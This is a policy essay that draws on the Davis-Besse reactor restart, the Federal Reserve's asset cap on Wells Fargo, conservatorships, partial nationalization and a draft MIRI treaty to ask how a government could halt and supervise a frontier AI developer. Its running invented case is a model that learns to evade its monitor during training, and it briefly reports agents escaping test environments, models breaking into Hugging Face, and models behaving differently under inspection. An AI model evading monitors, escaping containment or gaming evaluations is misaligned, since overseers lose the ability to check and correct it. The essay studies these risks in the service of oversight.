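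The NRC never got a complete explanation of the corrosion. FENOC's account was plausible, but no direct physical evidence showed how fast the cavity had grown or exactly how the damage had progressed. The NRC accepted the account because it fitted earlier cases of boric acid corrosion, and judged this enough to proceed with a different head. A regulator can therefore allow a restart without a full explanation if it knows the hazard from other cases and the company can replace the damaged part. If the NRC had insisted on certainty about the cause, the plant might never have reopened.

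### How the NRC judged safety culture

In its own analysis, FENOC blamed managers who had put production first and done the minimum to satisfy regulators. The plant lacked what is usually called a safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities that lead people to look for hazards, report them and fix them. No instrument measures it, so the NRC relied on several kinds of evidence.

The NRC first required FENOC to explain its own failure. In February 2003 the NRC found the first explanation too narrow, because FENOC had not looked hard enough at its engineering department and corporate offices. FENOC did more assessments, and in July the NRC accepted the full set. A company that cannot explain what went wrong probably has not fixed it, but a good explanation may not mean the problem is fixed, since hired consultants may have produced it.

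Inspectors then checked whether the reforms matched the causes, whether FENOC had carried them out, and whether it could tell if they worked. The early findings worried the NRC enough that it also examined whether employees felt free to raise safety concerns. To provide its own evidence, FENOC commissioned an outside evaluation, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), and surveyed its staff that November, as its chief operating officer told the NRC (Myers (2004), in *Supplement to the Integrated Report to Support Restart*).

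The most convincing evidence came from comparing FENOC's assessment of itself with inspectors' findings. On November 23, 2003, FENOC told the NRC that the plant and its staff would be ready to operate safely once they had finished a few well-defined jobs. Equipment and operating problems followed, and two NRC inspection teams raised further issues. The NRC postponed a meeting planned for December 18 to discuss the restart, and FENOC did not formally request the restart until February 12. The NRC treated the premature claim as further evidence that FENOC could not yet assess its own performance.

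This test would be harder to game than a survey. Managers can coach employees on what to tell a consultant, but they cannot easily predict which faults an inspector will find. If a company keeps declaring itself ready and inspectors keep finding serious problems, there is good reason to keep the plant closed, because its managers either do not know the plant's condition or are not being candid about it.

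The NRC concluded that the reforms had been effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the same conditions would not return, and it closed the item while FENOC still had improvements to make. The NRC never gave the culture a score, and two sensible inspectors could disagree about what counts as reasonable assurance.

Some critics thought the NRC was the wrong judge. Public Citizen's *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor* noted that the plant had also shut down in 1985 over a serious cooling problem, and argued that both the company and the NRC had little or no safety culture. The charge against the NRC had some force, since the reactor head had corroded under its supervision. The panel held frequent public meetings, but opponents had no formal way to contest the decision. According to the campaign group NIRS (2004), a licensing board refused to hold a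 hearing on whether the restart was legal and safe, and the Commission upheld that refusal in August 2004, months after the restart was approved.

### Supervision after the restart

In early 2003, FirstEnergy hoped to restart the reactor that April, but the NRC didn't approve the restart until March 8, 2004. A federal investigation into possible wrongdoing was still under way, but the NRC didn't delay the restart until the government had decided whom to punish. It reviewed the investigation's results so far, decided that they required no immediate action, and assigned a manager to watch for any new safety problem.

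On the same day, the NRC issued an order requiring FENOC, for five years, to hire outside organizations to assess its operations, engineering, safety culture and program for fixing faults. FENOC had to name the assessors 90 days in advance and send the NRC the results within 45 days of each assessment, with a plan for fixing any problems. It also had to shut the reactor down partway through the next operating cycle to look for leaks. FENOC consented, but the NRC (2004) had announced that it planned to issue the order whether or not the company agreed, and that it would not approve a restart until the conditions were in force.

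The NRC had found in November that FENOC was poor at assessing itself, so the order required outsiders to check its assessments. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC reviewed 20 of the outsiders' assessments from 2004 through 2009, verified the assessors' credentials and carried out its own inspections.

The special panel also stayed, with an extra inspector stationed at the plant and continuous observation while the reactor started up. Its charter, *Davis-Besse Manual Chapter 0350 Panel Charter and Process Plan* (Grobe, 2002), gave no end date. The panel would continue until senior NRC managers decided the plant no longer needed it, and the plant would then return to the same oversight as other reactors.

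### The cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of fraudulent accounts, and in 2016 the bank settled with two federal regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Federal Reserve concluded in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that the bank had pursued growth without properly managing the risks.

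On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve therefore capped Wells Fargo's total assets, such as loans and securities, at their level at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion. Its *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) measured compliance by the bank's average assets over two quarters, taken from a financial report the bank already had to file. Wells Fargo could still accept deposits and make loans. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the punishment unprecedented.

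The Fed also announced that the bank would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. Every current director had to sign the order. The order did not remove the chief executive, Timothy Sloan, who had taken over in 2016.

The order set out a sequence of steps:

1. Within 60 days, the bank had to submit plans for better oversight by its board of directors and better risk management. The Fed had to find them acceptable.
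2. The bank had to put the plans into practice.
3. Outside experts acceptable to the Fed had to review the improvements. If the Fed was satisfied, the cap would end.
4. Once the improvements had become part of normal business, experts had to review them again to see whether they worked and would last.

The fourth step was not a condition for lifting the cap. The bank could start growing again after the first review, but the rest of the order would stay in force while the Fed waited to see whether the reforms lasted. At Davis-Besse, the NRC added long-term supervision only when it approved the restart. The Fed's approach seems fairer because the bank knew from the first day roughly what it would face after the restriction ended.

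### Why it took seven years

Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident it would satisfy the order. In May 2018 Sloan told investors to expect the cap to last through the first part of 2019. In January 2019 he extended that estimate to the end of the year, and in April his temporary successor stopped giving dates. The cap lasted until June 2025.

*The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Financial Services, uses internal emails and Fed meeting notes to explain the first two years. The Fed rejected the bank's first plans in May 2018 as too incomplete to evaluate. After two extensions, the bank submitted new plans in October. The Fed rejected those in March 2019, citing "illogical timeframes" and so many small errors that they weakened the plan's credibility. In March 2020 the bank still had not completed the first step, which was to produce fully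 satisfactory plans.

One cause was haste. Wells Fargo itself had asked for the September 30, 2018, deadline for the first outside review, and its directors wanted the reforms in place by July 31. The bank's auditors warned that this left too little time to check whether the reforms worked. Fed staff also questioned the date and suggested that the timetable was flexible. After the first rejection, one director wondered whether the bank had rushed because it was eager to get past the order.

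The cap also changed what managers worked on. In January 2019 Fed staff noted that the bank's leaders were designing repairs around getting the cap lifted by the end of the year. A senior executive had already worried that the bank was so busy building risk programs that it was neglecting the risks themselves. In April the chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, warned colleagues that people were cutting corners on basic work the order required.

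Some of the bank's effort went into managing the Fed's impressions. In June 2018 Sloan formally asked the Fed for more time to develop a "robust response". Two days earlier, he had told three directors that the team was confident of finishing on time. He explained to them that a delay would make Norton, who had not yet started work, less likely to recommend fundamental changes, and would persuade the Fed that the bank cared most about getting the reforms right.

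The bank also lacked people who knew how to do the work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regional director recalled that it would often submit a "plan for a plan". Republican staff of the House Committee on Financial Services found that Wells Fargo was no closer to complying with its regulators' orders when Sloan resigned in March 2019 than when he took over, and that his team of insiders had not understood how large the problem was. OCC staff had regarded Sloan as part of the problem. The Fed had arranged for four directors to leave but kept the chief executive who would carry out the reforms, which may have delayed them by a year.

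The Democratic staff's account ends in March 2020, so the next four and a half years are harder to explain. Some of that time must have gone into carrying out the plans across one of the country's largest banks, because nobody could review the reforms before they existed. According to news reports that Warren cited in a letter to the Fed, Wells Fargo sent the Fed the outside review in September 2024. The Fed then took more than eight months to finish its own assessment and lift the cap.

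The bank may also have taken longer because a cap on growth costs little at first. An observer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo will need a formal vote from the Federal Reserve* (2018) suggested that the scandal may have slowed the bank's growth anyway. FENOC's reactor, by contrast, could generate no electricity until the NRC was satisfied. Size also explains some of the difference in time, because a bank with nearly $2 trillion in assets has much more to repair than a single power plant.

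### Who decided, and who checked

Under the Fed's original order, its staff could decide to lift the cap. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected, and in May 2018 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, agreed to have its governors vote on the decision, according to American Banker's *Wells can only ditch growth cap with Fed board vote*. *After Push from Senator Warren, Federal Reserve Will Require Public Board Vote* (2018), from Warren's office, adds that Powell would consider publishing as much of the outside review as possible. A vote makes senior officials answerable for lifting the cap too early, but it may also make them reluctant to lift it at all.

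Wells Fargo thought the test had become stricter. Sloan told directors that Fed staff now wanted to see reforms working before they would approve the plans, whereas the order had left outside reviewers to check whether the reforms worked. The order did not define an "acceptable" plan, so it is hard to say whether he was right. The bank had less to complain about than Anthropic did in June 2026, when nobody had given Anthropic any written conditions.

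The Fed relaxed the cap once. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it stopped counting toward it the loans that Wells Fargo made under two emergency programs for businesses (Federal Reserve, 2020). It required the bank to give any benefit from those loans to the US Treasury or to approved nonprofits, so small businesses could get loans without the bank profiting from the exception. An AI authority could do something similar, for example by letting hospitals keep using a restricted model while the developer charged them only what it cost to run.

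The bank chose and paid its outside reviewers, subject to the Fed's approval. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized this arrangement in a November 2024 letter, objecting to an analysis that "Wells Fargo purchased for itself" (quoted in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). She also pointed out that the OCC had just taken new action against the bank. However, the Fed also made its own assessment of the bank's governance and risk management.

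An earlier review at Wells Fargo shows why that second check matters. Under the 2016 settlements, the consulting firm Grant Thornton had to examine the bank's sales practices. The bank withheld board minutes and some of Sloan's emails, claiming legal privilege. When the firm's staff were later told that they had reportedly called the missing documents unimportant, one of them replied that the firm would never have claimed that, "since we do not know what we do not know." The European Commission's new right to give evaluators the same access as a developer's own employees would prevent much of this withholding.

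On June 3, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that Wells Fargo had met every condition for lifting the cap. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 5, 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended it after a second outside review. That left the bank with no public consent orders, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reported that one other public enforcement action was still open.

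### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NRC could judge the replacement head against an established engineering code, but no comparable code specifies how reliable an AI monitor must be. Suppose the developer in the invented case rebuilds the monitor that its model evaded, and outside testers find that the new one catches 97 of 100 attempts at evasion. The regulator would have to decide for itself whether 97 is enough, and the developer could reasonably ask why the threshold was not set at 95.

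Regulators could also compare Wells Fargo with normal banks. OCC staff told the House committee that its reliance on outside consultants was unusual among its peers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regional director thought its repeated bad plans were unusual too. At Davis-Besse, the final goal was a return to ordinary reactor oversight. AI has only a few frontier developers, and they may share faults. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments in 2026, so "as safe as its competitors" would be a poor condition for letting either company restart.

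FENOC could also replace the damaged part with one that had never corroded. The closest equivalent in AI is to revert to an earlier checkpoint, but that checkpoint may already contain the fault, undetected. The NRC could accept an incomplete explanation of the corrosion because engineers had seen boric acid damage before. An AI regulator has far fewer past cases to rely on.

Testing is also less reliable for AI, because a model, unlike a reactor's steel head, might behave differently during an inspection. An AI regulator also has to worry about managers doing this, as the NRC and the Fed did. Sloan's email about the extension is a good example.

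The comparison works better for judging the developer's management. The NRC found a usable way to assess safety culture, which has no engineering code either, and an AI regulator could copy the most convincing part of that method. Before a restart, the developer would declare in writing which faults remained in its monitor and its training tasks. Outside testers would then look for others. If they found serious ones, the run would stay stopped and the developer would have to try again. The regulator would learn something about the company's judgment even without an agreed standard for the model, although faults that both the developer and the testers missed would remain.

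The time these reforms took may be the hardest part to copy with an AI developer. FENOC's reactor was shut down for two years and then sold the same electricity as before. An AI developer that stopped training for two years would probably return with an obsolete product and without many of its best researchers. Wells Fargo survived seven years of restrictions because it could keep its existing business. A regulator that wants the developer to survive might let it continue some safe business while it reforms, such as selling older models that outsiders have already tested.

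### An asset cap and a computing cap

A cap on computing power looks like the AI version of the Wells Fargo cap. The developer would keep its existing business but could not use more computing power until it had improved its management. Such a cap makes the most sense when a company has grown faster than its ability to control what it builds, which is close to what the Fed found at Wells Fargo.

An AI developer's use of computing power would be harder to measure. The Fed needed only one figure from a form the bank already filed. An AI regulator would have to decide whether to count training, customers' use, internal use or all three, and how to treat chips that the developer rents from cloud companies or uses through a partner abroad. The regulator could probably solve these problems, but it would need to do so before the developer had a reason to exploit them.

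A fixed cap on computing power would also weaken as methods improved. Suppose a developer may use 100 units a year, and each year better methods halve the amount needed for a given result. After three years, 100 units would do what 800 would have done at the start, so the regulator would have to cut the cap to 12.5 units to hold the developer's abilities steady. Wells Fargo's cap, by contrast, became stricter over time because inflation reduced what $1.95 trillion was worth.

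A cap also would not remove a danger that already exists. In the invented case, the evasive model could keep running, and three hundred employees could keep using the earlier checkpoint, as long as the company's total computing use did not rise. The regulator would have to stop the evasive model separately and use the cap to limit what the company built next. California's proposed limit on automated AI research is a closer match to the Wells Fargo order, since it would restrict the particular kind of growth that officials fear.

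## Taking control of the developer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Reserve forced two companies to reform but left both in private hands. A government can also take over some or all of a company's decisions itself. People usually call this nationalization, a word that covers everything from a veto over a few decisions to the purchase of the whole company. The US government has not taken over a frontier AI developer, although in 2026 officials discussed buying shares in several, as Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?*

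### Degrees of nationalization

Ufberg reports in *What AI nationalization could really look like* that Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the center-right think tank Foundation for American Innovation, sees nationalization as a matter of degree. The most extreme form is buying the company. Hammond considers this implausible, partly because the leading developers are so expensive and partly because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. A milder form is a public fund that collects part of the profits. He thinks the government is most likely to own nothing and to get its way through contracts, export controls, security designations and pressure from the White House.

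*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 study from the research group Convergence Analysis, made much the same prediction. It listed thirteen groups of controls the government might combine, ranging from reporting rules to choosing a developer's executives, and predicted full nationalization only as a last resort. One of its authors added that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It treated limits on a developer's customers as a future possibility, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed such a limit on Anthropic. It also predicted that the government would avoid measures that inhibited American AI research, but the Commerce order locked many of Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's best models.

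The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts that government control will grow in stages. Officials would first demand information, then a say over training runs and releases, and then draw developers into classified work. They would consider a takeover only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. Four developments could push Washington toward the later stages: a model with a widely recognized dangerous ability, a major training run that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The last two have little to do with how safely a developer works, and a government that takes over because its armed forces depend on a model will be reluctant to switch it off.

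The table applies the main forms of control to the invented case, in which a model in training learns to evade its monitor.

| Form of control | What the government could do | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions under the Defense Production Act | Claim the developer's chips for other work, which might displace the training run | Completion or withdrawal of the order |
| A veto | Block a restart, if the veto covers training | Whatever the agreement provides |
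| Shares | Vote for directors who would fix the monitor, if the shares carry votes | Sale of the shares |
| Conservatorship | Replace the executives, keep the run off and have the monitor rebuilt | A decision that the company has recovered, or its closure |
| Purchase | Anything an owner can do | Resale, if it ever happens |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to influence industry in the interests of national defense. The Institute for Law & AI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the act's three surviving parts. Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities and make companies put certain contracts first. Title III provides financial support, such as loans and purchase commitments. Title VII lets the government demand information, and President Biden appears to have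 relied on it in 2023 when he required reports on the training and security of powerful models.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic change its terms of service. The dispute prompted *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, in which jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, works out what might happen if the government kept pushing.

The act is a poor tool for halting a project, because Congress wrote it to get things made. LawAI suggests that officials could use it indirectly, either by allocating scarce chips only to developers that met licensing conditions or by ordering developers that didn't meet them to put different work first. In the invented case, the developer might have to use its chips for a government contract, and the training run would stop for lack of them. LawAI calls such a use of the act unprecedentedly aggressive. It found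 that no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and that agencies used the priority power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get more masks and ventilators.

An order to repair the model would be harder still. As jhallard points out, it is unclear whether the act can force a company to make a new product, and officials cannot specify exactly how a retrained model should turn out. None of the three titles covers replacing a developer's managers.

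The act could help more if several developers wanted to stop. It protects companies from antitrust suits over agreements the president has approved, and LawAI thinks these could include agreements to pause large training runs or to set a common pace for them.

### Vetoes and shares

In 2025 the government began acquiring rights in companies that were not in trouble. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes three of the deals. The government agreed to buy nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It took an effective 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earths. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government obtained a "golden share", which gives it no ownership but lets it veto decisions such as plant closures.

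In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that each leading developer give the government a 5% stake, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, which adds that any deal would need approval from Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund that would take half the stock of the largest developers, with voting shares and equal representation on their boards, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.

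Both plans are mainly about sharing the profits from AI. Sanders's plan would also affect safety, because public directors with half the votes could probably block a training run they thought reckless. They could not order repairs if the other half of the board refused.

### Putting a dangerous model or project in public hands

Shahar Avin's blueprint for AI regulation would transfer a dangerous model to a public body but leave the company alone. In Avin's flowchart in *AI Regulation*, the developer of a new model first gets some years of exclusive use, an idea borrowed from drug patents. Outside auditors then reassess the model in light of experience and changes in society. If they find it acceptable, it becomes open source. If they judge it dangerous, ownership passes to a national body or an international consortium, which operates it safely.

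The developer would lose relatively little, because it would already have had its years of profit. But the transfer would come too late for most emergencies. If a model behaves in unexpected and risky ways during training, the blueprint calls for the developer to stop and report to the regulator, but the developer keeps the project. A transfer also would not prevent the developer's staff from building a similar model. Avin gives the status "not started" to the public bodies that would receive these models, and the flowchart has no step for giving a model back.

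Hastings-Woodhouse considers a much larger takeover, in which a single government project absorbs all frontier development, but takes no position on whether this would be wise. The government might not need to buy any company. Under the Defense Production Act, it could perhaps compel developers to accept contracts, then claim so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether the act allows this, especially if Congress and the courts have not agreed.

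Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse the project's most dangerous steps, including each training run at a new scale and each research use of a new model. The main precedent for appointing its members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. The president chooses up to five experts for that board, no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. Unlike the Energy Department, which can reject the nuclear board's recommendations, the AI project would have to follow its board's decisions. The board would need more than a simple majority for riskier decisions, such as restarting a halted run.

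Finding the members would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit from government testers and independent research groups, because the project might have drafted most of the developers' employees. She warns against assuming that any distinguished AI researcher would be suitable, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others. She concedes that the two are hard to separate, because fear of falling behind a rival country could affect how much risk the board accepts. The project would at least be free of domestic competition, which has already weakened companies' safety promises. But the government would both run and police the project, so it would matter a great deal whether the board could refuse a president who wanted results.

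### What a takeover would need

Seizing a developer's data centers would not give a government the knowledge its staff hold. According to jhallard, frontier developers have no settled method for making a good model, and what a few researchers know can make the difference between a leading company and an average one. These researchers can leave easily, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements and many of the best are already rich. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still trailed the leaders when jhallard was writing.

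In jhallard's scenario, the Pentagon demands an existing model from Anthropic, then the newest one, then a version that no longer refuses military requests. The company eventually complies, but a few senior people leave, probably starting with alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. The remaining teams slow down and investors get nervous. The government props up the company's finances in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

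That would be a disaster for a government that wanted the best model, but it would matter less to one that only wanted the project stopped. In the invented case, the government wouldn't need anyone to work 80 hours a week, and it could accept the company falling behind. But it would need the alignment researchers, who are the most likely to work out why the model evades its monitor. They might be more willing to stay for that work than to remove a model's refusals.

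The new managers would also need working access to the weights, the code and the computing clusters. Passwords alone would not be enough, because much of the knowledge needed to use a developer's training methods is unwritten. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company would have to cooperate too. Developers have promised to buy computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars. A conservator who stopped the training run would have to keep paying for idle chips, find another use for them or renegotiate the contracts.

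Somebody would then have to judge the research. Officials can easily check benchmark scores and audit records, but jhallard doubts that they can see what determines whether a research team is working well. A conservator without its own experts would have to rely on the employees whose judgment was in question, so it should bring in people who can read the training logs and repeat the key tests themselves. Classifying this work could exclude the many researchers at frontier developers who are in the United States on visas and might not get security clearances.

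Staff may not keep this much influence. jhallard expects power to move toward a small group of executives as developers automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under pressure, but one run by 15 executives is much more like an ordinary defense contractor. The executive-run company would be easier to take over but possibly harder to repair, because if the evasive model had been doing most of the research, the conservator might find that no human employee fully understood the work.

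### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Conservatorship is supposed to be temporary, but the best-known American example, that of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has lasted since September 2008. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders and package them into securities, which frees up money for more home loans. Both got into severe difficulty in the financial crisis, and the government stepped in to prevent their collapse (Financial Express, *Michael Burry shifts Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac bets*, 2026).

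The Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which Congress had passed that July, provided the legal basis. The act created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and let the agency take charge of either company for the purpose of "reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up" its affairs. A conservator could take the steps needed to make the company sound and solvent. The act set no deadline, and it did not clearly require the agency to return a recovered company to its shareholders.

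FHFA took over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. It replaced both chief executives and kept the companies operating. The Treasury promised enough money to keep them solvent. In return it received senior preferred shares, which are paid before any other shares, and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock for almost nothing.

The conditions for leaving then changed several times:

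- In 2008, FHFA said it would end the conservatorships once it had restored the companies to a safe and solvent condition.
- In 2012, FHFA and the Treasury agreed that nearly all the companies' profits would go to the Treasury. The companies could no longer build up the capital they would need to stand alone.
- In 2019, the Treasury began letting them keep more of their earnings. An agreement in January 2021 allowed them to leave without its consent once they had capital worth 3% of their assets and the main lawsuits were over.
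- In January 2025, the Treasury took back its right to refuse.

In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration expected to deal with the companies' ownership in 2027 or 2028. His priority was to avoid widening the gap between mortgage rates and the government's borrowing costs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. That condition concerns the housing market, so the companies could be in excellent health and still not meet it. *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) reports that the effort to privatize them had collapsed by mid-November.

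Courts did little to speed the end of the conservatorships. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that FHFA had not exceeded its powers by giving up the companies' profits, because a conservator could act in the interests of the public as well as the company. Shareholders won a separate claim for damages, and in July 2026 an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $812 million against FHFA, but this did not end the conservatorships.

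The Treasury also has a large financial claim on the companies, which the investor Michael Burry puts at about $388 billion. The claim grew with the companies' capital after the Treasury let them keep their earnings. Burry estimates that converting it into common stock would shrink existing shareholders' portion of the companies by at least 90%. The Treasury could make a great deal of money by selling those shares, so it has a financial reason to leave as well as to stay. But any plan for leaving must now settle who gets hundreds of billions of dollars, however safe the companies have become.

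A conservator of an AI developer would have even less guidance. A balance sheet at least shows whether a company is solvent, but the developer in the invented case might have plenty of cash and a model that nobody can monitor. Congress would have to define recovery in some other way, perhaps as rebuilding the monitor and having outside testers fail to defeat it. It should also forbid the conservator and the Treasury from rewriting the conditions between themselves, as happened with Fannie and Freddie in 2012. The two companies could survive 18 years of government control because their basic business barely changed, but an AI developer would probably lose its researchers long before then.

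### Would the government restrain a company it owned?

President Trump stopped calling for Intel's chief executive to resign once the government took a stake in the company, and he later boasted about how much the stake had gained, according to Engadget. The purchase may not have caused the change, but many people worry that owning part of an AI developer would make a government more favorable to a company it is supposed to restrain.

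The investment newsletter scenarica quantifies the conflict in *The Shareholder's Brake* (2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion. If safety officials wanted to delay a new model for six months, and the delay would reduce the company's value by a tenth, the public's stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The 50% stake that Sanders wants would lose $42.6 billion. The public fund's manager would have a duty to raise the potential loss, and scenarica expects this pressure to influence officials over many such decisions, even if they resisted it in any single one.

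Governments have previously owned companies they also regulated, including banks and carmakers. As scenarica observes, those two roles rarely clashed, because a regulator and a shareholder both want a bank to be solvent. AI is different because a safety regulator sometimes has to destroy value on purpose.

Political pressure may also lead a state owner to keep a dangerous project running. Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* gives two examples of government interference: France used its stake in Renault to prevent plant closures, and the Trump administration used its U.S. Steel veto to keep an Illinois plant open. Voters who received a yearly dividend from AI companies might demand similar intervention to keep an AI project going.

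One reply is to keep the government's stake small and passive. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) suggests non-voting shares whose returns go into a separate fund instead of the general budget. This would limit political meddling, and officials who never saw the money might worry less about losing it. But a non-voting stake still adds a conflict of interest, and it gives the government no power to restrain the developer.

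Anthropic would rather pay a tax than hand over shares, and scenarica thinks a government that taxes developers can still say no to them. But a halt reduces taxable profits as well as share prices, so taxing developers differs less from owning shares in them than it seems to. Whether the government's income depends on one developer or on all of them matters more. If officials halted one company and its customers moved to a rival, a tax on the whole industry would bring in about as much as before. A fund with equal stakes in every developer, as Altman proposes, would also recover much of its loss. A government with either arrangement would find it much harder to halt the whole industry, and one that owned a single developer would find it hard to halt that developer.

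Supporters of public ownership can also argue that private owners have a worse conflict of interest. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs. Private shareholders bear the full cost of a delay but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, whereas a government has to answer for both. A state owner might therefore be more careful than a private one. But it would probably be less careful than an independent regulator with no shares, which the government can set up without buying the company. The government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without owning any of OpenAI.

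If a government has to take over a dangerous developer, it could avoid most of the conflict by taking control without a claim on the profits. A golden share could give it a veto over large training runs and nothing else. A conservator could work at public expense and leave the shares with their current owners. The Treasury acquired its huge claim on Fannie and Freddie because they needed its money, and a dangerous but solvent developer would not need it. But the developer could quickly come to need money if the halt drove away investors while it still had to pay for computing power.

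## Treaty proposals to halt all frontier training

If a government takes over one dangerous developer, the company's rivals can continue their own training. Several groups have therefore proposed treaties that would stop the most advanced training everywhere, including at companies that have done nothing wrong. The companies would keep their managers and owners, but no company could resume frontier training by fixing its own faults.

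The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement in fifteen articles. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist yet.

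### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its Executive Council, initially just those two countries, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would write the detailed rules and coordinate monitoring. The council would appoint the body's director-general and could recall them at any time. Either government could veto the body's decisions.

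*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave more power to an international agency, which had its own monitoring role and a 15-seat council that decided most matters by majority. The later draft relies much more on American and Chinese intelligence. Abecassis, one of its drafters, compares the coalition to a defensive military alliance between former rivals.

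### The computing limits

The draft limits training by the number of computing operations a run uses, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. |
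| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for safety evaluations or medical technology |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited, with the same exceptions |

A set of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, the set would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data center with 100,000 of them could perform 10^24 in under three hours. The draft therefore requires countries to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could keep using them to run existing models.

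The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computing as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it.

In the hypothetical case of the model that evades its monitor, the reinforcement learning would have to stop and could not resume even if the monitor were fixed. But the three hundred employees could apparently keep using the earlier checkpoint, because the draft mostly does not restrict running existing models. This is a serious gap, because a ban on further training would not have stopped OpenAI from running the models that broke into Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues warn that controlling the use of dangerous models would take more invasive measures.

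### Restrictions on research

Like the cap on one developer's computing power, a fixed limit on training would weaken as methods improved. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations could match what 10^24 achieves today, without needing approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

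The agreement therefore restricts research too. The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers research on better training methods, training across many sites or on consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and more efficient chips. Officials would either monitor a line of research or ban it, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. The later draft adds a list of approved techniques, and training runs large enough to need approval could use only those.

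Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. It would still change the companies a great deal, since a frontier developer could keep its board, customers and data centers but have no lawful work for most of its research staff.

### Inspections and force

Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. To make up for this, both countries could verify compliance independently under the draft, using satellites, power records, interviews and defectors. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum.

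If a country trained a prohibited model, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb the data center, even if the country had never joined the treaty. A single member could do this on credible evidence without waiting for a vote. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

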